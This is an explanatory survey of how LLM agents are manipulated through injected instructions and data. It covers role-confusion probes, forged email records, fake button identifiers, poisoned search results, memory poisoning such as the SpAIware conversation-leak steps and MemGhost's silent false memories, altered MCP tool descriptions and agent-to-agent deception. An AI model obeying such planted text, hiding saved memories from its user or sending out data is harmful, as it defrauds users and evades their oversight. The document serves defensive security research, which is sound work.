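Ye and colleagues next asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page and gave it access to a folder containing a file of simulated passwords. The page contained a command to send the file to an outside address. They kept the command's wording the same but varied the text around it using 212 templates. Some templates stated that what followed came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the message formats of other models, and 30 gave no sign of any role. The researchers measured Userness on the command's tokens alone, before the model had written anything in response to the page.

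Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% of the time in the highest. Templates that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. So an attacker can change a command's Userness simply by stating whose command it is. Userness also predicted success among templates that declared the same role. In the paper's regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4).

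These 1,000 attempts varied the declared role and the formatting. The evidence on style comes from a different experiment, in which Ye and colleagues tested an attack that adds text in the style of a model's own reasoning to an untrusted message. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they reworded the added text in plain prose but kept the same argument.

Newer models show a similar but weaker link between probe scores and attack success. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI trained role probes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and tested them on 2,000 attacks per model. On Qwen, a successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input 82% of the time and a failed attack 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Gemma, the figures were 80% and 76%.

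A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did better, at 95% and 89% for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey's probes also measured resemblance to system text, not user text, so this is only a partial replication. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had failed at first, and the researchers then strengthened them with a directive presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. Such a directive could independently raise both the probe's score and the attack's chance of success.

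### Whether confusion causes obedience

The same worry applies to the original result. A thermometer reading predicts who is ill, but cooling the thermometer does not cure them. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), made this comparison in a replication on gpt-oss-20b, using 16 harmful requests and a single consumer graphics card. His main results pointed the same way as the paper's. He then tried to find out whether the direction the probe reads affects what the model does.

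He first used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states without changing the text. Pushing plainly worded attacks towards "reasoning" raised their CoTness but did not make them succeed more often. His steering was evidently too weak for this result to count against the paper. As a control, he built a second vector from the difference between successful and failed attacks, and it barely changed the success rate either.

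Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the imitation reasoning with those of its plain version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size had the same effect, so he could not attribute the drop to the role. He leaned towards the thermometer explanation because about 95% of the difference between styled and plain hidden states lay outside the directions the probe uses, and because the probe no longer predicted success once he held style fixed.

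One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post that the probe was meant only as a measuring instrument. The claim that confusion about roles causes obedience rests on the agent experiment. The command in that experiment was always the same, and the confusion was measured before the output, so obedience could not have caused it. A hidden common cause would have to respond to both real tags and false declarations of a role, and also affect compliance. The author argued that anything that did all this would be the perceived role or a part of it.

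This is a good argument, but it depends on the templates affecting obedience only through the perceived role, and they might also affect it in other ways. The model may treat a statement that the user wants something done as permission, while still classifying that statement as part of a web page. A template that looks like a fragment of code may make a command seem inactive. The regression controls for the declared role but not for every such difference between templates.

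Other interventions give the causal claim some support. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes tests on 100 pairs of prompts with Qwen-2.5-7B, in which researchers swapped only the part of the hidden state that lay along a role direction. The swap strongly affected which tool the model chose, although a probe could read the role before the swap had this effect. The two prompts in each pair required different tools, so the result shows that the choice is sensitive to this direction but does not isolate the effect of role. In early, informal tests on gpt-oss-20b, steering injected commands towards "user" also raised attack success.

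Edelman and colleagues used a simpler method. After an attack, the user quoted part of an earlier message and asked the model whether the user had sent it. In tests on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the models misattributed a passage from a tool's output to the user exactly when it came from an injection that had fooled them. This is hard to explain unless the models had some real confusion about the source. The question is a poor way to detect attacks, though, because an attacker can add an instruction about how to answer it.

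### Cues other than style

Edelman and colleagues dispute that models judge who is speaking by style alone. They distinguish cues in a message's content, such as its style and meaning, from cues in its structure, such as the role tags around it. An attacker cannot insert a real role tag, but can type ordinary characters that resemble one.

To compare the two cues, they asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one version, they merged several genuine messages into one, so the content suggested the wrong role without any imitation tags. In the other, they filled every message with random web text to remove clues from style, then added imitation tags. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by the content but was misled by the imitation tags, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by the content. The results depend on how the question is worded, so they are better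 evidence that both cues matter than of how much a particular model relies on each.

This extends the evidence to closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot probe. Probe results also depend on the data used to train the probes. Ye and colleagues trained theirs on single messages. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations, made of random tokens, detected impersonation much better, even when compared with the best of more than 100 variants of the earlier design.

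### Perceiving a role and memorising attacks

Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to upload a password file, and it doesn't upload the file. Ye and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and others, offer two explanations. The agent may have recognised the command as part of a tool output, which has no authority. They call this role perception. Or it may have learned in training that requests for password files are usually attacks, which they call attack memorisation.

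Role perception and memorisation give the same score on a test made of familiar attacks. Memorisation works on a new attack only if the attack resembles an old one closely enough, whereas role perception would still work because the command would still be in a tool output, however the attacker phrased it.

Memorisation also causes problems when there is no attack. A model that has learned to treat uploads as suspect may refuse one that its user wants. Ye and colleagues report that most closed frontier models now resist their test attack, apparently by treating text that sounds like their own reasoning as suspect. The researchers consider this a safety problem in itself, because a model needs to rely on its genuine reasoning.

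The probe results make memorisation plausible but do not prove it, because they show how a model represents a text, not why it refuses. Edelman and colleagues tested this more directly by training copies of Qwen3.5-27B, which initially failed every one of their attribution tests that contained an imitation. After training on messages with misleading content, one copy answered all new examples of that kind correctly, but none that imitated Qwen's own tags and only 36% of those with other imitation tags. A second copy, trained on imitation tags, answered all new examples of that kind correctly but still failed every test with misleading content. Neither copy had learned to rely on the real tag, which would have solved both kinds of test.

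An experiment with a small artificial model suggests why. Edelman and colleagues first trained the model on clean conversations, and it learned to judge roles by content. They then trained it on messages whose content belonged to the wrong role. It shifted its attention to the markers between messages but did not distinguish real markers from imitations, because its training had never required it to. This is only one way such training can go wrong, but it resembles the SecAlign comparison described earlier, where a model trained to resist injections replied to more of the emails that falsely claimed authority.

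A third possibility, besides perception and memorisation, is that a model registers an attack correctly and complies anyway. Better perception of roles would not help with such failures. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that a probe could detect an attack at early layers of Qwen3-4B, but that interventions on the hidden states before layer 19 hardly ever changed the model's decision. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly noted the risk and then took an action that did nothing to avoid it.

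### Moving the same instruction between roles

Researchers can also test how much a role matters by moving an instruction from one role to another. According to Ye and colleagues, earlier studies that did this often found that the output did not change. Moving an instruction usually changes its position as well as its role, so it is hard to attribute the result to either one.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested separately how role, position and a plain-text label naming the source affect which instruction a model follows. They varied these three factors while keeping the wording fixed. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote 1,080 scenarios in which several sources give instructions that no single reply can satisfy, and the researchers reviewed each batch. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a memory note each demand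 a different capitalization style for the same field names. A program checks whose instruction the model followed. The researchers collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in 26 configurations, running most models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Position had a large effect. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. That share fell to between 23% and 63% when the same lines came in separate messages. When an operator's instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line most of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the operator above the user, followed the operator's instruction in 63% and 76% of these conflicts.

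Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's instruction first, either in the real system message (the developer message, for gpt-oss) or as labelled text in a user message. Surprisingly, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models were less likely to follow the instruction over a competing one when it came in the real role. This held in all 26 configurations, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points.

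The drop may come from the instruction's position relative to the tool descriptions rather than from the system role itself. These models' chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system message, so using the real role placed the instruction next to them, while the labelled version came after them. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

The gpt-oss results also show that a role can strongly affect which instruction a model follows. When the operator's instruction came last, the models followed it about 88% of the time in the developer role, compared with 54% to 63% when the same words appeared as labelled user text. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed the tag in four models, including these two. The findings are compatible because Laddha and colleagues used short, plain instructions that did not try to imitate another role.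 A model can use the tag to decide between two ordinary instructions and still be misled by text that imitates another role well.

Models may also distinguish between roles without acting consistently on the distinction. *Who is In Charge?* reports that a model detected conflicts between system and user instructions but did not consistently favor the system instructions. The model was worse at detecting conflicts between people of different social standing, yet it consistently favored the person of higher standing.

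## How content steers a model without giving it an order

A model that never obeyed instructions in documents would still pay a fraudster's invoice, because the invoice contains a false account number rather than an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts that separating instructions from data would not stop an attacker from poisoning the arguments of an agent's tool calls.

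Documents can also steer a model through the examples they contain. Whoever selects, orders and frames the documents also influences the model, even if every word in them is true.

### False facts

Resistance to injected instructions gives little protection against injected data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack on GPT-5.2 with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, chat, file storage and travel planning. The success rate was 0.2% for the 935 attacks that injected instructions and 49.1% for the 108 that injected data.

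The data attacks rely on forgery. An email reaches the model as a record with several fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. The attacker writes a body that contains what looks like a second record, with someone else's address as the sender. An ordinary program would treat all of this as body text, but the model often treats it as another email. Even a crude imitation can work. In a separate test of GPT-5.2, forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the standard version.

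The same trick worked on commercial products. Browser agents refer to the buttons on a page by short identifiers, often consecutive numbers. Choi and colleagues put a fake "read more" button in a product review and gave it the identifier of the real "buy now" button. An agent that tries to read more reviews then clicks "buy now" instead, while still working on its user's task. Claude in Chrome and two other agents were vulnerable, but ChatGPT Atlas was not, because it used random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

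Detectors trained on injected instructions are a poor defence against content that steers a model without giving it an order. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks.

A false account number in an invoice, unlike a forged sender, involves no mistake about who wrote something, because account numbers belong in the body of an invoice. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested falsehoods like this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions, and had another model rewrite the search results to include a wrong answer. The models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They repeated made-up names and implausible values 36.9% of the time, and answers to an unrelated question 12.6% of the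 time.

Believing a search result is often reasonable, since search is meant to supply what the model does not know. But the models also gave the plausible wrong answer to 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did better on a subset of the questions, adopting roughly half of the plausible wrong answers, and between 33% and 40% on questions they could answer unaided.

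These rates probably overstate what a typical attacker could achieve, because Yang and colleagues used the same wrong answer for every search on a question, while an attacker may control only one page among many. They also mostly measured what the models told the user rather than what the models did. One of their tests comes closer to the invoice case. Six models had to find a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. The models got more than 98% of the tasks right when both tools returned correct results, but only between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

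### Examples that act like training

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the invoice assistant looks up ten old emails and the payments that followed to see how the company handles such requests. If an outsider has planted several examples in which the company paid without a purchase order, the model may follow that pattern, even though none of the emails tells it to.

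Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding text to a context is mathematically equivalent to editing the model's weights. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, consists of repeated blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context into a vector, and a second network multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W. Call the vector a when some passage is missing from the context and a′ when it is present. To get the effect of the passage without including it, one needs a change ΔW for which

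(W + ΔW) a = W a′

The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers in place of vectors, let W be 4, a be 2 and a′ be 3. With the passage, the result is 4 × 3 = 12. Without it, the formula adds ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2 to W, and (4 + 2) × 2 is also 12. The full version for real transformers also adjusts a second set of parameters, but the principle is the same.

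The model never actually makes this edit, and the edit that would match the passage is different for each token. The equivalence also holds for any text at all, and even for a model with random weights, so it does not in itself show that the model learns anything. For that, Dherin and colleagues turn to a simplified case in which a model predicts a number y from a number x by multiplying x by a weight ω. With a simplified form of attention and suitably chosen weights, reading a set of example pairs has exactly the effect of one step of ordinary training on them:

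new ω = ω − η × sum of (ω xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Here η sets the size of the step. Suppose η is 0.1 and ω is 1, so the model predicts 10 when x is 10. One example that pairs x = 1 with y = 3 raises ω to 1.2 and the prediction to 12. Ten copies of that example raise ω from 1 to 3 and the prediction to 30. Someone who can add examples to the context can therefore change the model's predictions without writing any instructions.

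Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on problems of this kind. Over 100 test tasks, the model with the examples and the edited model without them agreed to about one part in a million. In another experiment, they compared the implicit edits with real training on the same examples. The two reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions.

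All this evidence comes from small models that predict numbers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory but left models trained on language for future work. The results explain how examples can have the effect of training, but they do not show how many planted invoices would change a deployed agent's behaviour. The implicit edit also disappears when the text leaves the context, unless the agent has saved the text to memory.

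### Selection, order and framing

Anyone who decides which documents reach a model can mislead it with true statements. Suppose 190 of a supplier's 200 customers are satisfied, and a search tool returns five reviews. If all five come from the ten unhappy customers, the model gets a false impression of the supplier even though every review is true.

Further searching helps only if it turns up something different. Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify doubtful results with more tool calls. The models still adopted 70.0% of the plausible wrong answers from search, down from 75.4% without the instruction, probably because further searches returned the same wrong answer.

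The order of content matters too. Laddha and colleagues found that models mostly followed the first of two conflicting instructions in the same message. Models may treat conflicting facts differently, however.

To test the effect of framing, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as the result of a tool call, as information from the user, and under a heading that marked it as context. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models repeated it.

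| Presentation | Search results | Document summary | Result of a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| From the user | 77.4 | 36.7 | 1.8 |
| Context heading | 82.7 | 37.4 | 3.8 |

Presentation made little difference to the summaries, a moderate difference to the search results and a very large difference to the calculations. Models that almost never accepted a wrong sum from a user accepted it from a code tool 40% of the time. Presentation may not explain all of this, because the three conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools and in how the exchange was structured.

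Explicit labels had much less effect. When Yang and colleagues marked false search results as having low reliability and told the models to take the label into account, the models adopted 70.3% of them. With a high-reliability label, they adopted 74.9%, about the same as with no label, so forging that label would not have helped an attacker in this test.

### Prompts as programs

A context can also determine which computation a model carries out. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting a single, fixed transformer can be Turing-complete, which means that with suitable prompts and enough time and memory, the transformer can run any program that a computer can run.

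In this construction, the prompt is a program in a tiny language with commands to move along either of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another command depending on what is on the tape, and halt. The transformer executes these commands one by one and writes down each step. It has no other memory, so it works out what is on the tapes by rereading this log. A program that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer takes on the order of t log t steps here. The transformer's weights are the same for every program, so the prompt alone determines which program it runs.

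Qiu and colleagues designed those weights by hand. They also assumed exact arithmetic and a form of attention that uses only the best-matching tokens, whereas real models spread attention over many. Their proof therefore shows what a transformer can do, but not that training produces one that does it.

Other researchers have shown something similar with trained models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a single system prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro carry out all 2,027 rules of a universal machine, which can run any program. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with a Llama 4 model and a universal machine of 1,857 rules. For each rule, the model reads two symbols from the front of a string and adds one or two to the end. Software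 outside the model moves it along the string, which must be able to grow without limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues even got networks with random weights to follow the rules, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. They conclude that training makes this computing power accessible through ordinary language rather than creating it. However, the trained encoder and decoder may account for part of the result.

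None of this shows that an email can reprogram a deployed assistant. The text that turned Llama 4 into a general-purpose computer was its system prompt, which an automated search had refined using the rules the model got wrong. The context contained no competing instructions, whereas an attacker's email appears alongside the operator's rules and the user's request.

Prompts also have limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that no transformer can solve every task with text prompts of practical length. One reason is that there are far fewer short prompts than possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, for example, there are about 10,000 prompts of up to two tokens but a million answers of three tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt produces only one answer to a given question, so short prompts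 cannot produce most of the answers. This does not contradict the result of Qiu and colleagues, who built a special transformer for the purpose.

Yu and colleagues also found that as a prompt grows very long, the question makes less and less difference, until the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. In principle, then, an attacker could keep a request from affecting the answer by adding enough text. The amount needed depends on the model, and the theorem does not give a figure for deployed models.

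### Noninterference

Computer security has a strict definition of being safe from untrusted data. A system satisfies noninterference if its trusted outputs do not depend on its untrusted inputs. If t stands for the trusted inputs, and u and u′ for any two versions of the untrusted ones, then

output(t, u) = output(t, u′)

For a language model, the two sides are probability distributions over outputs.

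An assistant that reads documents usefully cannot satisfy noninterference in everything it does. Suppose it receives two genuine emailed invoices that differ only in the amount, £480 and £620. If it pays both correctly, its output depends on untrusted input, which violates noninterference. To comply, it would have to choose the amount without using the email, and if a hundred amounts were equally likely, it would be right at most 1% of the time. Even an assistant that ignores every instruction in the email violates noninterference when it uses the email to get the amount right.

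Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. Its strict mode also tracks cases in which untrusted data affects what the agent does next without being copied. In that mode, none of the 108 data attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an agent without the defence. Other parts of CaMeL's design may account for some of that loss.

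The loss is hard to avoid because nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a context affected a given output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a system which tracks data therefore has to assume that every part did. Once the invoice assistant has read one email, everything it produces counts as untrusted. The usual remedy is endorsement, a rule that lets a specific piece of untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

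The company might endorse the amount in an email for payments below £1,000, but take account numbers only from its own supplier file. The email would still influence where the money goes, because the assistant uses the supplier's name in the email to look up the account number. A fraudster could get the assistant to pay the wrong supplier, but not an account outside the file.

### False documents also mislead people

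A sceptic could reply that all information influences whoever acts on it. Fraudsters sent false invoices to human clerks long before there were language models, and a clerk who never let a letter affect a payment would be useless too. Models are also not unique in being able to run any program. Lewandowski and colleagues compare a model to a person who follows a book of rules with pencil and paper and can in principle carry out the same computations.

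The sceptic is right that there is nothing special about content influencing a model. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested people on the same false material, so their figures do not show that models are more gullible than people. People may also be unreliable checkers of an agent's work. When coding agents asked for permission to run an attacker's command, they cited a forged comment from a project's maintainer as justification. Choi and colleagues expect that many users would approve such requests, but did not test this.

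Some differences between a clerk and a model do favour the attacker. A mail program shows a clerk the sender's address in a separate part of the screen, where nothing in the body can overwrite it. A model receives the address and the body as one stretch of text, which makes the forged records possible. A fraudster gets few chances to practise on a particular clerk, but can try thousands of invoices on a private copy of an open model. An invoice that works may well work again at every company that uses the same model in a similar way.

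Models also pass on false content after apparently detecting it. When one large Qwen3 model repeated a false result from a code tool, its written reasoning referred to a conflict 96.0% of the time and included the correct value 64.2% of the time. Across Yang and colleagues' search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained plausible false content included a warning to the user. An automated payment based on such an answer may go through before anyone reads the model's reasoning.

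Companies expect clerks to miss some false invoices, so they keep suppliers' bank details in a file that outsiders cannot edit and require a second signature for large sums. The same precautions can protect an AI assistant, provided software outside the model checks each payment before it goes out.

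## Inputs that persist and spread: memory, tool descriptions and messages between agents

A false invoice emailed to the assistant can misdirect one payment. If the assistant saves false details from it to memory, they can affect every later payment to the same supplier, long after the email has left the context. Saving text to memory also tends to obscure its source, so a model that would have treated a stranger's email with caution may rely on its own note about that email.

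### How an email becomes a company rule

Suppose a fraudster posing as the supplier Acme writes in an invoice that Acme no longer needs purchase orders for small sums. The table shows what happens to that sentence in an assistant that summarises each session and loads those summaries into the system prompt.

| Stage | Text in the context | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the email arrives | "As agreed with your finance team, invoices under £2,000 no longer need a purchase order." | Tool |
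| Monday: the model summarises the session | "Acme and finance have agreed that invoices under £2,000 need no purchase order." | Assistant |
| Next week: software loads the saved note | "Acme: no purchase order under £2,000." | System |

The email contained a claim about an agreement, which the summary stated as fact. The note reads like company policy, and the sentence now appears among the operator's rules although nobody granted it any authority. The fraudster never gave the model an order, and an honest assistant might well have written the same summary.

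*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often outside content looks like part of the user's own history after a model writes it into memory. It tested six open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In the AgentDojo tasks, this happened to 95.8% to 100% of the outside content, even where few attacks succeeded directly. Larger models may attribute content more carefully. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models that were not under attack also recorded permissions that nobody had granted.

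An agent can also lose track of where text came from when the text passes through a trusted tool. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a synthetic test of a defence that rated each memory by the trustworthiness of its source. When the attacker's text arrived through a trusted tool, it received the tool's high rating and the attack always succeeded. The attack's success rate fell to zero only when the text kept the low rating of its original source. The researchers did not build the tracking needed to do this in practice.

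### Who can write stored text

Memory is one of several ways text can persist or reach a context its author never saw. This table shows the usual roles, but products differ.

| Carrier | Who can write it | When it enters the context | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The user, and the model under the influence of anything it reads | At the start of every session, or when a search finds it | System or tool |
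| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool's server | Whenever the tool is connected, even if the model never calls it | System |
| Skill | Its publisher and, in some agents, the model | When a task matches it | System, user or tool |
| Project instruction file | Anyone who can edit the project, sometimes including the agent | At the start of a session | System or user |
| Shared knowledge base | Every contributor | When a search finds a matching passage | Tool or user |
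| Message from another agent | That agent, under the influence of anything it reads | On arrival | Tool or user |

### Long-term memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents come to save a memory:

- A text tells the model to save something.
- The system prompt tells the model to save whatever seems useful, and a text seems useful.
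- The context is nearly full or the session ends, so the software has the model condense the history. Engineers call this compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

Outside content can shape what the agent saves in all four cases, and Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no check on what the model decides to save before it is written to the store.

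A planted memory does harm only if the agent saves it, retrieves it later and then acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these three stages separately. The design of the memory system greatly affects the odds at each stage. Dash and colleagues ran two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. When a document contained a plausible false fact and no instruction, OpenClaw saved it 8.3% of the time, and 5.9% of the saved facts influenced a later session, for a combined rate of about 0.5%. For Hermes, the rates were 64.5% and 42.1%, or about 27% combined. Hermes saves more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, whereas OpenClaw, in these tests, retrieved a memory only when the model called a search tool.

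Attackers can also exploit compaction by repeating a claim in several places, because a model condensing a long history tends to treat repeated claims as important. Hermes saved 85.2% of the claims planted this way and OpenClaw 45.1%.

**SpAIware.** In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the best-known attack on a commercial product's memory, that of ChatGPT. He describes it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. ChatGPT has a tool for saving notes about its user. In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make the model call this tool and save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

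A month later, he sent OpenAI a complete attack that used the memory to steal conversations. It relied on the way chat apps display images. If a reply includes an image from an outside server, the app requests the image's address, and whoever runs the server can read any text that the model put in that address. The attack worked as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page or document.
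2. Text in it made the model save a memory containing an order to leak the user's conversations.
3. The user started a new conversation, and the software loaded that memory into the context.
4. From then on, the model added an invisible image to its replies and put the conversation into the image's address. The app requested the image and so delivered the text to the attacker.

The user had to open the page only once for the injection to continue in every later conversation, whereas an ordinary injection would have ended with that first conversation.

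OpenAI had known about the image trick since April 2023. In December 2023, it added a check on addresses, but the check ran in the app itself and only the web version had it, so the macOS app released later was vulnerable. OpenAI's fix to the macOS app in September 2024 stopped the leak through images, but Rehberger pointed out that websites could still plant memories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes the attack as tampering with trusted storage, because third parties should not have been able to alter what ChatGPT treated as the user's own preferences. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* attack, a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the model then carried them out before answering each of the user's questions.

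**MemGhost.** *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often a single email could plant a false memory in a personal agent without its user noticing. The researchers put one malicious email among ordinary ones on a working mail server and let the agent process the inbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it in a new session. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one case in which the false memory was that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a US payment service, had risen to $10,000.

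The researchers trained a model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They tried its emails on an imitation of a typical agent and rewarded those that made the agent save the memory without mentioning it. In the test, MemGhost wrote one email for each of 56 new cases, with no feedback from the target. Against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, the full attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the mail on a schedule and in 75.0% when the user asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five handwritten attacks, including a plain request to save the memory silently, never succeeded against either model.

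These rates overstate how often an arbitrary lie from an arbitrary sender would succeed. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted directly. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could block it.

The attack was much harder to hide when the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full success against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the report helps only if the user reads it and deletes the entry. Screening the emails did little, since the detector DataSentinel missed 91.6% of the malicious emails.

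Screening does even worse against false memories that contain no instruction. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested the memory software of the author's own company on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations. The attack added 360 false entries, three for each of 120 questions, or 1.2% of the store. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage screen that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the false entries. One entry put the user's Spotify playlists at 15 instead of 20, an error no filter could detect without already knowing the correct number. However, the attacker had the advantage of knowing the questions in advance.

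### Tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools that other companies run. Software often loads tool descriptions from MCP servers into the system prompt, so a description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool.

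*MCPTox* (August 2025) tested such attacks on a range of prominent models, using real tools from 45 MCP servers. The most vulnerable agent carried out more than 72% of the attacks, and every agent refused fewer than 3%. Most of the failed attacks must therefore have failed for reasons other than refusal, such as the model overlooking the planted text or making a mistake. Models released since then may do better.

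An operator can read a description before approving a tool, but the server can send a different one afterwards. Microsoft (2026) illustrates this with a finance team whose agent handles suppliers' invoices. The team adds an outside tool that validates bank details, and the team's service owner approves it. Later, a developer changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice data with its request, and the tool returns a plausible answer. The agent has permission for every step. Microsoft names no victim but reports that attackers used techniques of this kind against business agents in 2026.

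Even well-known companies change their tools often. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which are packaged links to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed. Developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. After ChatGPT introduced a field for the purpose, 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context. One included an instruction for agents to send the developer feedback whenever a tool gave a poor result, which could include whatever the user was working on.

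PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and it did not show that any of them were malicious. Still, the tools agents were using in June had often changed since operators approved them in May. In its listing for one connector, *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that developers' tools will stay the same.

### Skills and project instruction files

A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People install skills and project instruction files so that the agent will follow them. A filter that looks for instructions is therefore of little use, because it would have to distinguish harmful steps from useful ones.

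Some agents also write skills for themselves. Hermes turns completed tasks into skills without inspecting the result. Dash and colleagues got a harmful step into a saved skill in 58.3% of their attempts, and in 61.7% of those cases the step affected a later session. The researchers warn that repeated use can entrench such a step, because Hermes revises its skills after running them and treats any step that caused no error as sound.

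An email can also plant text in an instruction file. OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which it loads in every session. MemGhost's training gave full credit for planting a false memory in a file of this kind, but only a fifth as much for planting one in notes the agent would have to search for.

### Shared knowledge bases

When several people's agents read from the same collection, one contributor can influence all of them. Karunanidhi cites PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack in which researchers planted five texts for each question and the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. Those texts were optimised for the search system, unlike the plain falsehoods in Karunanidhi's own test.

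Shared storage can also reveal information without any attack. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that serves a research group and saves useful methods in a common playbook. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent records the preferred settings. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first member's unpublished research. Similarly, if an accounting firm ran the invoice assistant for several clients with one memory, the assistant could disclose one client's negotiated prices to another.

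### Messages between agents

Suppose one agent reads the company's mail and another makes its payments. The mail agent reads the fraudster's invoice and asks the payment agent to pay Acme £1,900. The payment agent receives a request from an agent it trusts, with no sign that a stranger supplied the details. If it checks only who sent the message, it will miss the fraud, because the sender is genuine.

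Agents from different companies can also mislead each other. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity showed how they had made ChatGPT's browser agent order a cheap item from Amazon. The agent then persuaded Amazon's shopping agent, Rufus, to swap it for an Xbox, as SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports.

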